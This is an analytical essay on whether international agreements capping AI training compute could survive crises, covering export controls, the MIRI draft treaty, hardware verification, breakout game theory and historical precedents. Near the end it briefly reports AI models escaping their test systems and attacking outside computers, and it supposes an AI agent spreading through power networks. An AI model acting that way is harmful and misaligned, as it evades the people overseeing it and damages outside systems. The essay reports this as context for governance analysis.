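The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent them in other countries. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an interim final rule that increases scrutiny of chip sales to third-party data centres abroad (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must now identify their end users. Exporters also face extra licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where US officials see a higher risk of diversion. Tang reports that the rule took effect immediately, but *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers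 Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) says it took effect on November 19, the day of the Shenzhen summit.

China's strongest leverage comes from rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, after new US tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and some foreign car factories soon ran short of magnets. That September, the United States extended its export blacklist to companies majority-owned by firms already on it. China responded in October with much wider controls, some covering foreign products that contained small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. At the end of the month, the two governments agreed to suspend their newest rules for a year.

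On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas. It does not cover foreigners' use of the model through a website or app, or technology that is already public. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

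EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the United States and eight partners agreed in November to identify and safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. The pact's stated purpose is to protect its members from China rather than to limit what they build.

### Why the controls may tighten in a crisis

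The promises in the repeated game depend on mutual benefit, but a government imposes export controls on a rival to harm it. The government therefore has little reason to lift them except the cost to its own companies and the fear of retaliation.

During a war or a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks, a government could restrict chip exports to keep the chips for itself and away from an opponent.

Fear of retaliation has sometimes restrained the United States and China. It helps explain their truce of October 2025, which came after each had shown that it could hurt the other. Trump also suggested in November 2026 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, as Tang reported. But the administration issued its new rule on the day Trump left for Asia to meet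 Xi. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who thought the new curbs would test the two countries' improved relations. If relations had already broken down, fear of damaging them would not restrain either government.

Export controls also make a later agreement harder to verify. They encourage smuggling, which leaves more chips with no known owner, and they give China a reason to build its own supply chain. Most proposals for limiting AI depend on the few companies that now make advanced chips.

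### A cap on training

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. They define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and want to postpone it, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

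The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Parties may not allow a training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, while smaller runs need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ applies to further training of existing models. These limits are strict enough that they would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

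The draft would give each government 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a registered facility. Companies would keep their chips and could still run existing models for customers, but inspections, cameras and power measurements would be used to check what the chips are doing. The draft would also require new chips to be tracked from the factory and restrict research into better training methods. Such research has cut the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability by about two thirds each year.

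If a party suspects a hidden site, it can request a challenge inspection, and the host must grant access within 24 hours of approval. But approval requires consensus on the draft treaty's Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Both would still have satellites, spies and whistleblowers, and the draft offers whistleblowers asylum.

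Finding hidden chips is probably the hardest part of enforcing an agreement on chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) and concluded that finding hidden chips would be the first task to fail if dangerous training came to need fewer of them. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

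Supplier records, inspections and interviews could narrow the gap. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that developers are getting better at spreading training across many smaller clusters. Small clusters look much like ordinary buildings from above.

### How long a banned run would take

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second during training if half its capacity goes to useful work. A training run's duration is its total operations divided by this speed and by the number of chips. The table includes a run of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the cap, as an illustrative guess at what a state would need for a real advantage. The power figures use the estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts.

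| H100s or equivalent | Power (megawatts) | Time to reach the cap of 10²⁴ | Time for a run of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 13 | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 130 | 3 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000,000 | 1,300 | 17 minutes | 12 days |

A large data centre can cross the cap in hours, too quickly for any inspection to stop it. The cap can work only if runs somewhat above it are still fairly harmless, so that other states have time to act before a run becomes dangerous.

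Suppose a state hides 100,000 chips and foreign intelligence agencies become suspicious after 30 days. Under the draft, the accused state would have five days to explain itself, and inspectors could enter within another day if the Council approved at once. If governments then took two weeks to agree on a response, they would act on day 50, when the larger run would be less than half complete.

A million chips use about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, so a state could hardly hide them in one place. It could instead expel the inspectors from data centres it had already registered. Other governments would know immediately, but they would have only 12 days to stop the run. The explanation and inspection could take six of those days, and an inspection would be pointless if the state had already refused entry.

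Better algorithms would shorten all these times. If the historical trend continued for three years, the same result would need 27 times fewer operations. The hidden site with 100,000 chips would then finish in about four days, well within the 30 days it is assumed to work before anyone suspects it. A site with 10,000 chips would need 43 days. Such progress is the main argument for restricting research as well as chips, but a few researchers with ordinary computers are much harder to monitor than a data centre.

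### Chips that enforce the rules

A different approach is to build verification into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips that share a tamper-resistant casing with a second processor. This processor can produce trustworthy records of what the chip has computed, or block certain computations. Rival governments would have to design it together, or each supply some of the parts, so that neither had to trust the other's work.

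Under a verification-based agreement, states use the records to prove they are keeping the rules, and other states retaliate if the proof stops. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips themselves block uses that break the rules. Every member of a small group of "approvers", probably major powers, must digitally sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules expires after a set period, such as three months, so nobody can keep using an old one. A chip without a valid version shuts down or runs only basic tasks.

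Expiry creates a new risk that an approver will refuse to sign until it gets its way. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority of approvers extend the old rules. That would not help if the United States and China were the only approvers, since both would have to agree. A dispute about Taiwan or tariffs could then shut down data centres around the world.

These chips are also not ready. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that mechanisms able to resist a capable state would take another two to five years to develop. Inspectors would still have to check existing chips that lack these mechanisms.

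### When breaking the agreement would pay

Critics often object that the first state to break an AI agreement would gain too much. Aarne and Petrie test this with a model of two rival states. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. If one breaks it, both race, and the winner gets V. There is a probability p that the race ends in a catastrophe, which is worth 0 to both, as is losing. The state that breaks the agreement first has a chance q of winning if no catastrophe occurs. Keeping the agreement is therefore better when

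V × (1 − p) × q < 1.

In their example, V is 1.5 and p is 10%, so breaking the agreement pays only if q is above 74%. If p were above a third, it would never pay. (The paper prints a different limit for this last case, 1/V, which does not follow from its own inequality.)

Some crises raise the threshold and others lower it. The table varies the assumptions, including the value of keeping the agreement, which replaces the 1 in the inequality.

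| Situation | Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe in a race | Value of keeping the agreement | Breaking it pays if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aarne and Petrie's example | 1.5 | 10% | 1 | 74% |
| A war makes the limits more costly | 1.5 | 10% | 0.7 | 52% |
| An AI disaster makes a race look more dangerous | 1.5 | 30% | 1 | 95% |
| Leaders expect a decisive victory | 3 | 10% | 1 | 37% |

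If rivals detect a breach quickly, the state that breaks the agreement has only slightly better than even odds of winning. The agreement could then easily survive an AI disaster and barely survive a war, but it could not survive a widespread belief that the winner would dominate the world.

The model probably makes agreements look more stable than they are. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most states would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.4 instead of 0, the threshold in the original example falls from 74% to 65%.

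A state may also break the agreement because it fears that its rival is about to. Suppose the first state to break it has a 60% chance of winning. Breaking it first is then worth 0.81 and being second is worth 0.54, compared with 1 for each state if both keep it. A state does better to break the agreement once it thinks there is more than a 41% chance that its rival is about to. An emergency that interrupts inspections could raise a state's estimate above that level, even if neither state had wanted to cheat.

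Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would usually be more stable than one whose fixed rules are enforced by the chips themselves. If one state leaves a verification-based agreement, the other can immediately use its own chips without limits, so the first gains little. If the chips enforced the rules, a state that secretly found a way around them could build a large lead while its rival's chips were still restricted. But a verification-based agreement could also collapse very suddenly, since every party would still have powerful data centres it could use in a race.

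### Terms for leaving

The proposals differ sharply on how a state may leave. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party can withdraw with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" endanger its supreme interests. Before leaving, it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Other states could still attack its AI facilities after it left if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

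A government in an emergency is unlikely to accept these terms. Giving up all advanced AI hardware may well hurt it more than cheating would, so it would probably keep its chips and expel the inspectors. The terms are deliberately harsh, for fear that one country's exit would start a race, but they deter a country from leaving honestly more than from cheating.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes easier terms, with a five-year cap during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties cannot agree on these conditions, they may extend the cap for two years or let it end. A state can leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months,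 so members would have time to leave before the newcomer overtook them.

Four months is a short notice period for a treaty. Finke cites a study of 86 agreements in which 72% had longer notice periods. Parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, had to give two years' notice. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons keeps a withdrawing state bound for as long as it is in an armed conflict. This rule would stop a country from leaving when it most wanted the weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty.

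If the fixed five-year term ended during a war, the parties might be unable to negotiate a renewal, and the cap would lapse without anyone breaking it.

### If inspectors cannot get in

When Russia and the United States paused New START inspections, their missiles stayed in service. The Scher draft would instead require operators to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot adequately check. This gives a host country a strong reason to readmit inspectors. But if a pandemic grounded flights, the host would have to switch off chips that its hospitals and banks were using, and few governments would do that merely because foreign officials could not travel.

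Cameras and power meters could fill the gap for a while. Satellites would be less useful, since they can show that a data centre is using power but not whether it is training a new model or running an old one.

A pandemic would disrupt verification least if it were built into the chips, which could keep sending records with nobody on site. Built-in verification would be less reliable in a war. Aarne and Petrie expect that inspectors would still have to look for signs of tampering, and a state could claim that bombing had destroyed chips it had moved to a secret site. They call this the "missing chips problem". One remedy is to require each chip to have an operating licence that must be renewed regularly, so that others can refuse to renew it if the chip goes missing.

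### If a state claims it needs the computing power

The draft treaty limits training AI models much more than using them. During an epidemic, a government could still run existing models to search for drugs, as long as the chips remained under monitoring. It would need an exemption only to train a model above the cap, and the treaty's technical body can grant one for medical technology.

Suppose health officials want to train a biology model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the cap. On 10,000 chips, the training would take about six days. The United States or China could veto an exemption, perhaps because the same model might help someone design a weapon. If the argument lasted two weeks while people were dying, the health officials' government might start without permission.

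An agreement could approve certain kinds of emergency training in advance. A government that used this exception might have to train with foreign inspectors watching, share the finished model, and then leave its chips idle for a set time. This would work like the escape clauses in trade agreements.

Military need is harder to accommodate. The draft allows less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites but does not exempt defence, because the other party often fears models that help an army. A state at war would have to comply, withdraw with a year's notice or cheat. With ruleset-based chips, it would also need its rival's signature to change the limits. Aarne and Petrie suggest a permanent allowance for small computations and for models that the approvers have already judged safe. This would protect hospitals but would not meet a military's need for a new model.

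### If a government seizes foreign-owned chips

American companies own large data centres in other countries, and a host government might take them over in an emergency. The US government could block further chip sales to that country, but it could not use export controls to recover the chips already there.

A government that seized chips on its territory would not necessarily violate the Scher draft, which lets a government take ownership as long as the chips stay registered and monitored. It would violate the draft if it shut out the monitors or moved the chips without permission. Scher and colleagues also mention putting important data centres in third countries so that the host country could confiscate or destroy them if their owner left the agreement. That safeguard depends on the host staying neutral, which is far from certain in a war.

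Operating licences would limit what the new owner could do. If a government seized 100,000 chips whose licences had 90 days left, it could perform about 7.7 × 10²⁶ operations before the chips shut down, roughly three quarters of the larger training run in the table. With a week left, it could perform only 6 × 10²⁵. Short licences are much safer against theft, but with them a broken communication link or a diplomatic quarrel would disable honest users' chips within a week.

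### Whether any such agreement can last

Aarne and Petrie trace the objection about instability to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that nuclear arms control was fairly stable because neither side could quickly gain a decisive advantage by breaking out of it. With AI, a lead of a few months might be decisive, particularly if models could speed up the research that produces their successors.

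This amounts to claiming that V is very large in the model. If winning is worth five times as much as keeping the agreement, a state with even odds should break it unless the risk of catastrophe is above 60%. Supporters of an agreement mostly dispute the value of winning or the speed of a breakout. Aarne and Petrie reply that if verification is nearly instantaneous, a state would have to gain its decisive advantage within hours, which they did not consider plausible in 2025.

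Their reply is weaker today, because models now do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. Scher and colleagues warned that monitoring would become harder once running an existing model could itself advance AI, because inspectors would have to check how people use models as well as how they train them. They recommended stopping before that point.

As a last resort against a party determined to cheat, the draft permits sabotage, seizure and military strikes, and calls for the other parties not to retaliate. This may deter a small country, but it is hard to believe that China or the United States would accept a strike by the other on its data centres when both have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, but those attacks also ended inspectors' access to the most dangerous material.

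The paper acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, and proposes building towards it in stages. At an early stage, the United States and China would tell each other where their large data centres are and give notice before major training runs. Neither would have to give up any chips, so each would gain less by abandoning the arrangement in a crisis. The notices would also help both sides by making a sudden increase in activity less alarming, much as missile launch notices do.

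## What the cases have in common and where they differ

No government has yet had to keep or break a limit on computing power in an emergency, so the best evidence on whether such a limit would hold comes from older arrangements. These failed in two main ways. Governments kept scarce goods from allies as well as rivals. They also stopped inspections, meetings and calls when relations between rivals collapsed, even though nothing was scarce. No single safeguard prevented both kinds of failure.

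### The cases side by side

| Case | Kind of emergency | Rivalrous? | Friends or rivals | Exit terms | What broke | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical supplies, 2020 | Pandemic | Yes | Both | Trade law allowed bans during shortages | Exports, even between EU members | Trade treaties; most EU sales resumed within about a month |
| COVAX | Pandemic | Yes | Mostly friends | Members could buy separately | Deliveries in early 2021 | The pool and its later deliveries |
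| Outbreak warnings | Epidemics | No | Both | No penalty for silence | WHO advice against travel bans | Prompt reports by South Africa and Uganda |
| Flu samples | Threat of a pandemic | No | Both | No clear duty to share | Indonesia's sharing | The laboratory network |
| Space station and ITER | War | No | Rivals | A year's notice; members that leave ITER still pay | Very little | Both projects |
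| ExoMars, CERN and the Arctic Council | War | No | Rivals | Expiry, or members could just stop | Russia's role in the rover and at CERN; Arctic ministers' meetings | CERN's agreement with the Dubna institute; Arctic working groups |
| New START | Pandemic, then war | No | Rivals | Fixed term | Inspections, then data | The limits, roughly, until expiry |
| Inspections in Iran | War | No | Rivals | No right to suspend, according to the IAEA | Checks on bombed sites | Visits to Bushehr |
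| Oil stocks, 2026 | War | Yes | Friends | Each government chose its contribution | Some fuel exports | The joint release |
| Dollar swap lines | Financial panic, then pandemic | No | Friends | The Fed can let temporary lines lapse | Nothing for members | Lending and repayment |
| US-China crisis calls | Military incidents | No | Rivals | Either side can ignore a call | Calls in 2001 and 2023 | Calls in 2020 and 2021 |
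| Tests of US AI models, 2026 | Suspected flaw in one model | Partly | Friends | Companies or Washington can end access | British early access in September, and probably all access in June | The network of institutes; access returned |

Scarcity explains part of the pattern, since sharing masks and vaccines were two of the clearest failures, but IEA members released oil even when it was scarce. Friendly governments also hoarded, though they resumed cooperation faster. Britain regained early access to American models in less than three weeks, while New START inspections never resumed.

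A dozen cases are too few to separate these causes, because the cases differ in several ways at once. Most are also famous, so arrangements that kept working through a crisis without attracting attention are probably missing.

### Mutual dependence and reserves

Mutual dependence helped keep the space station going and bring about the US-China truce of 2025, but it did not save ExoMars or stop India from halting vaccine exports. Dependence seems to work only when a break would quickly hurt both sides and neither could soon find a substitute. Joint testing of AI models does not meet those conditions.

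Setting resources aside beforehand has the best record for scarce goods, but it matters who controls them when the crisis comes. IEA members and the Fed controlled their own oil and dollars, whereas COVAX's doses were in Indian factories and Italy's masks were in a French warehouse. A shared reserve of AI chips would have the same weakness, since the country hosting it might want the chips for itself. Even a government with reserves may restrict exports, as Hungary did in 2026.

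### Escape clauses

None of the cases properly tests the theory of escape clauses, in which a government suspends a duty, accepts a penalty for doing so and then resumes it. Under world trade law, governments could ban mask exports without penalty. Russia suspended New START although the treaty did not provide for suspension. The joint pause in inspections in 2020 was in effect an unwritten escape clause with no end date.

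Koremenos (2016) studied 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, chosen at random from the UN's treaty collection (opening chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*). *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, a later chapter of the same book, reports that 19% of the agreements had an escape clause and 70% had provisions for withdrawal. Only 13, about 6%, had neither of these and no time limit. An AI treaty that members could leave but not suspend would therefore be fairly typical.

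Koremenos argues that the details of these clauses matter. Some require a government to get approval or prove hardship before it suspends a duty, and withdrawal clauses set different notice periods. These conditions make it harder for a government to use a clause just because a promise has become inconvenient.

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, tested whether flexible rules help international organisations survive. They studied 150 organisations between 1815 and 2014. By the end, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by successors, and 9 had become part of other bodies. Clauses on escape or withdrawal had no significant effect on death or replacement.

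This is weaker evidence against escape clauses than it may seem. Debre and Dijkstra count a right to suspend a duty and a right to leave as the same feature. Most of the organisations had similar rules on leaving, which makes any effect hard to detect. The study also measures whether an organisation survived, whereas escape clauses are meant to help members resume keeping their promises.

A deeper problem is that states choose rules to suit the cooperation they expect. Suppose an escape clause cuts the failure rate of risky agreements from 40% to 20%, while safe agreements fail 20% of the time without one. If governments put clauses only in the risky agreements, both groups will fail at the same rate. A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that the clauses did nothing, although they had halved the failures among risky agreements.

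Koremenos's central thesis is that states match the design of an agreement to the problem they face. The sample includes only agreements that came into force, so it leaves out negotiations that failed because nobody could find acceptable terms.

The United States and Russia already expected to cooperate for decades, which may be why they built a space station that neither could run alone. The Fed lent to central banks that it trusted to repay. Copying the design of either arrangement would not create the same expectation or trust.

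### Technical bodies with authority to act

Expert staff helped the Fed and the IEA respond quickly. The IAEA also has experts, as well as legal authority, but it cannot enter a site that the host government has closed. In an emergency, control over money or supplies is more useful than a right to demand access when the host government refuses it.

Technical organisations have survived political upheaval better than other international organisations. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2021), in *What kills international organisations?*, followed 561 organisations created between 1815 and 2006 and found that 216 had ceased to exist. Between 1914 and 1923, 46% of non-technical organisations ceased to exist, compared with 11% of those handling technical matters such as postal services and measurement standards. Between 1939 and 1949, the figures were 38% and 16%. The pattern reversed during the Great Depression,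 when 29% of technical organisations and 24% of the others ceased to exist. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that the technical organisations ran out of money.

Young organisations were especially vulnerable. Between 1939 and 1949, the death rate was 55% for organisations less than ten years old and 27% for all organisations. That is a bad sign for the AI arrangements, nearly all of which are less than four years old.

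The International Bureau of Education, a technical body, survived the Second World War by changing its work. It could no longer hold its annual conference, so it sent books to prisoners of war and issued postage stamps to pay for them. By the end of the war it had sent more than 600,000 books. A network of AI testers might similarly switch from comparing methods to helping members identify a model used in an attack.

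But formal powers did not always save an organisation. The European Commission for the Danube could collect tolls, borrow money and issue binding rules without its members' approval. It sold bonds to survive a war in 1866, but Germany left in 1936 and declared the commission dissolved in 1940. After the war, the Soviet Union and the Western powers could not agree to revive it.

Debre and Dijkstra found that the number of staff best predicted whether an organisation died. Their estimates imply that organisations with more than 50 staff had a 77% to 90% lower risk of dying in a given year, depending on the period and the other factors included. Only four large organisations in the sample died, among them the League of Nations. Wars between members had no significant effect, which seems to conflict with Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's results. Debre and Dijkstra reply that major shocks mainly kill organisations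 with few staff.

The staff figures probably exaggerate the effect. Exact numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the missing numbers were for organisations that had failed. Where they lacked a number, Debre and Dijkstra counted an organisation as small unless the available descriptions suggested a large staff. Some failed organisations may therefore count as small only because few records of them survive. Powerful states also give more staff to organisations they value, so staff numbers may partly measure political support. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this second problem but do not try to resolve it.

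*COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2021) covers how 75 major organisations responded to a single emergency from March to June 2020. Of these, 22 did nothing or only issued statements, 35 used their existing tools, and 18 took on new tasks or created new tools. An organisation with ten times as many staff was 1.6 times as likely to respond at all. Formal authority mattered much less, although there was weak evidence that letting staff propose policies helped. Having both the United States and China as members made no significant difference.

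The researchers judged these responses from the organisations' websites, and bodies with more staff may simply publish more. They did not measure whether the responses worked. The WHO, for example, counts as having expanded its work, but it could not get countries to follow its travel advice.

These studies only indirectly support the proposal for a jointly funded secretariat for the AI testing network. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts only organisations with a charter, at least three member states and independent staff. That excludes the US-China channel, which has two members, and the testing network, which is a voluntary arrangement without a founding treaty.

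Organisations with large and varied memberships are also more likely to survive, according to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations*. This may be partly because useful organisations attract more members. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that organisations tend to survive when the dominant state in their region leaves, and that many such states return, often after reforms. The testing network might therefore survive an American departure, but its members would still need access to American models to do much of their work.

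An organisation's work can continue after it closes. Dijkstra et al. (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, looked at 26 major organisations that had closed and found that in 21 cases some of their legal arrangements or assets continued elsewhere. For example, the International Refugee Organization shaped the design of the UN refugee agency. The AI testing network's methods could also survive its closure, provided somebody had written them down.

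### Protection for those who report and separation from wider quarrels

Governments have hardly tried protecting countries that report a danger. South Africa and Uganda reported outbreaks despite the risk of travel bans, but they could not have hidden them for long. Protection could matter more for AI accidents, which may be easier to hide. The 2011 flu framework is the closest practical example, but no pandemic has tested it.

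Keeping cooperation separate from a wider dispute is harder than writing an agreement that says they are separate. The Arctic Council stopped meeting because of the war in Ukraine, although its declaration excludes military security, and Russia and China have both tied arms control to other disputes.

A separate legal basis gives an arrangement some protection, as it did for missile launch notices after Russia suspended New START. The AI incident channel has no such independence, because the officials who negotiated it also handle tariffs. Moving it to a separate office with its own written procedure would make an ordinary trade dispute less likely to interrupt it, though a leader could still close it.

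### Whether crises create cooperation

Some researchers see crises as the best chance for cooperation on AI. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that enforceable agreements are nearly impossible at present because the United States and China each want an advantage, international institutions are weak, and companies have far more expertise than governments. They argue that a crisis could change this by making inaction too damaging and temporarily weakening those who would block an agreement. They point to the Chernobyl disaster, which led to new nuclear safety rules, and the financial crash of 2008, which led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter international rules for banks.

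Several of the arrangements in the table of cases, or their predecessors, began in response to an emergency. The oil embargo of 1973 led to the IEA in 13 months, and the convention on reporting nuclear accidents came into force six months after Chernobyl. The Moscow-Washington hotline opened ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. The Pandemic Agreement, which followed COVID-19, has still not taken effect. Under that agreement, rich countries and their companies are meant to share valuable products with everyone, whereas the hotline and the nuclear convention mainly involve governments sending messages.

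The Chatham House argument is mostly about what happens after a crisis. Chernobyl is a success if judged by what followed, despite the Soviet government's silence during the accident. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that crises do not reliably produce good rules and that the opportunity to make them soon passes. In their view, crises lead to better cooperation when institutions, experts and monitoring systems already exist. They therefore recommend drafting treaty texts in advance and giving AI security institutes a formal role in emergencies.

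Anton Leicht is more pessimistic about advance agreements. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, he calls meaningful ones "nearly impossible". He argues that the United States wants little from other countries on AI, and that verification could expose secrets about its leading models. Governments also disagree about how important AI is. Even if they compromised, AI might develop so quickly during the negotiations that they would want different terms by the end. His example is the EU's AI Act, which officials began as a technical law on consumer products and had to rework once leaders saw AI as an economic and strategic issue.

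Leicht expects narrow deals at hurried summits instead, and warns that these can be bad or short-lived. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran addressed one clear danger and won support from the United States, Russia and China, but the United States withdrew three years later. Leicht therefore wants experts to prepare short proposals that leaders could adopt separately and at short notice.

The US-China agreement of September 2026 is some evidence against Leicht's view, because the two governments agreed to a channel before any global AI emergency. But they left nearly all the difficult terms undefined, as Leicht would predict. The agreement also came two months after AI models escaped their test systems and attacked outside computers. If those incidents influenced it, the channel is a reaction to a small crisis.

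The historical cases suggest that an agreement made in reaction to one emergency can also serve as an advance agreement for the next. Governments created the IEA in reaction to one oil crisis, and it was ready for later ones. The same could happen with AI if the first serious accident frightens governments but leaves them able to negotiate. Relying on this would be risky, since nobody can choose how large the first accident will be.

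### Where AI differs

Private companies made the masks and vaccines that governments fought over, but AI companies also hold much of the knowledge about the danger. Officials can count masks in a warehouse, but they may need a company's help to find out what its model can do or whether it has escaped. Wilkinson and colleagues note that Britain initially gave its AI institute £100 million over two years, less than the major laboratories spend in a week. A channel between governments will therefore be slow unless companies have to report quickly to their own governments. The flu framework's contracts with vaccine manufacturers may be a useful precedent, because they bind companies directly.

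Sharing a warning about AI does not use it up, but sharing the details may still be risky. A full test report could show a rival how to defeat a model's safeguards or break into a system whose flaws nobody has fixed. Leicht notes that even a model's size or the computing power used to train it may be a strategic secret. New START's inspectors faced a similar problem and counted covered warheads without seeing their design. AI testers could likewise share a result, such as whether a model can carry out a certain kind of attack, without sharing the instructions that produced it. The recipient would then have to trust the tester or repeat the test, which requires access to the model.

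AI emergencies may also leave less time for diplomacy. IEA members took 11 days from the start of the war with Iran to agree on an oil release, which was quick. An AI agent that spread through power networks could do most of its damage in an afternoon. Some AI emergencies would be slower, like the cyberattacks of autumn 2026, which built up over months. For the fast ones, governments would have to decide beforehand who may order a shutdown and on what evidence. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing shutdown procedures and defining what would trigger them. But a trigger can miss the main harm, as the IEA's did in 1979, so officials should also be able to act before an event meets one.

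The most unusual difference is that a dangerous AI model may also be the best remedy for the harm. Laboratories can likewise use virus samples to make vaccines or to do harm, but nuclear warheads cannot repair the damage from a nuclear attack. The June order on Anthropic's models also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that used it to repair software flaws.

In a larger attack, one government might want to shut a model down while another was using it to restore its hospitals. Both could be acting honestly, so better verification would not settle the dispute. An agreement could reduce the problem by letting a short list of defenders keep using a suspect model under close monitoring. Governments would have to choose those defenders before an attack, when no country yet knew whether it would want the model shut down or still be using it.
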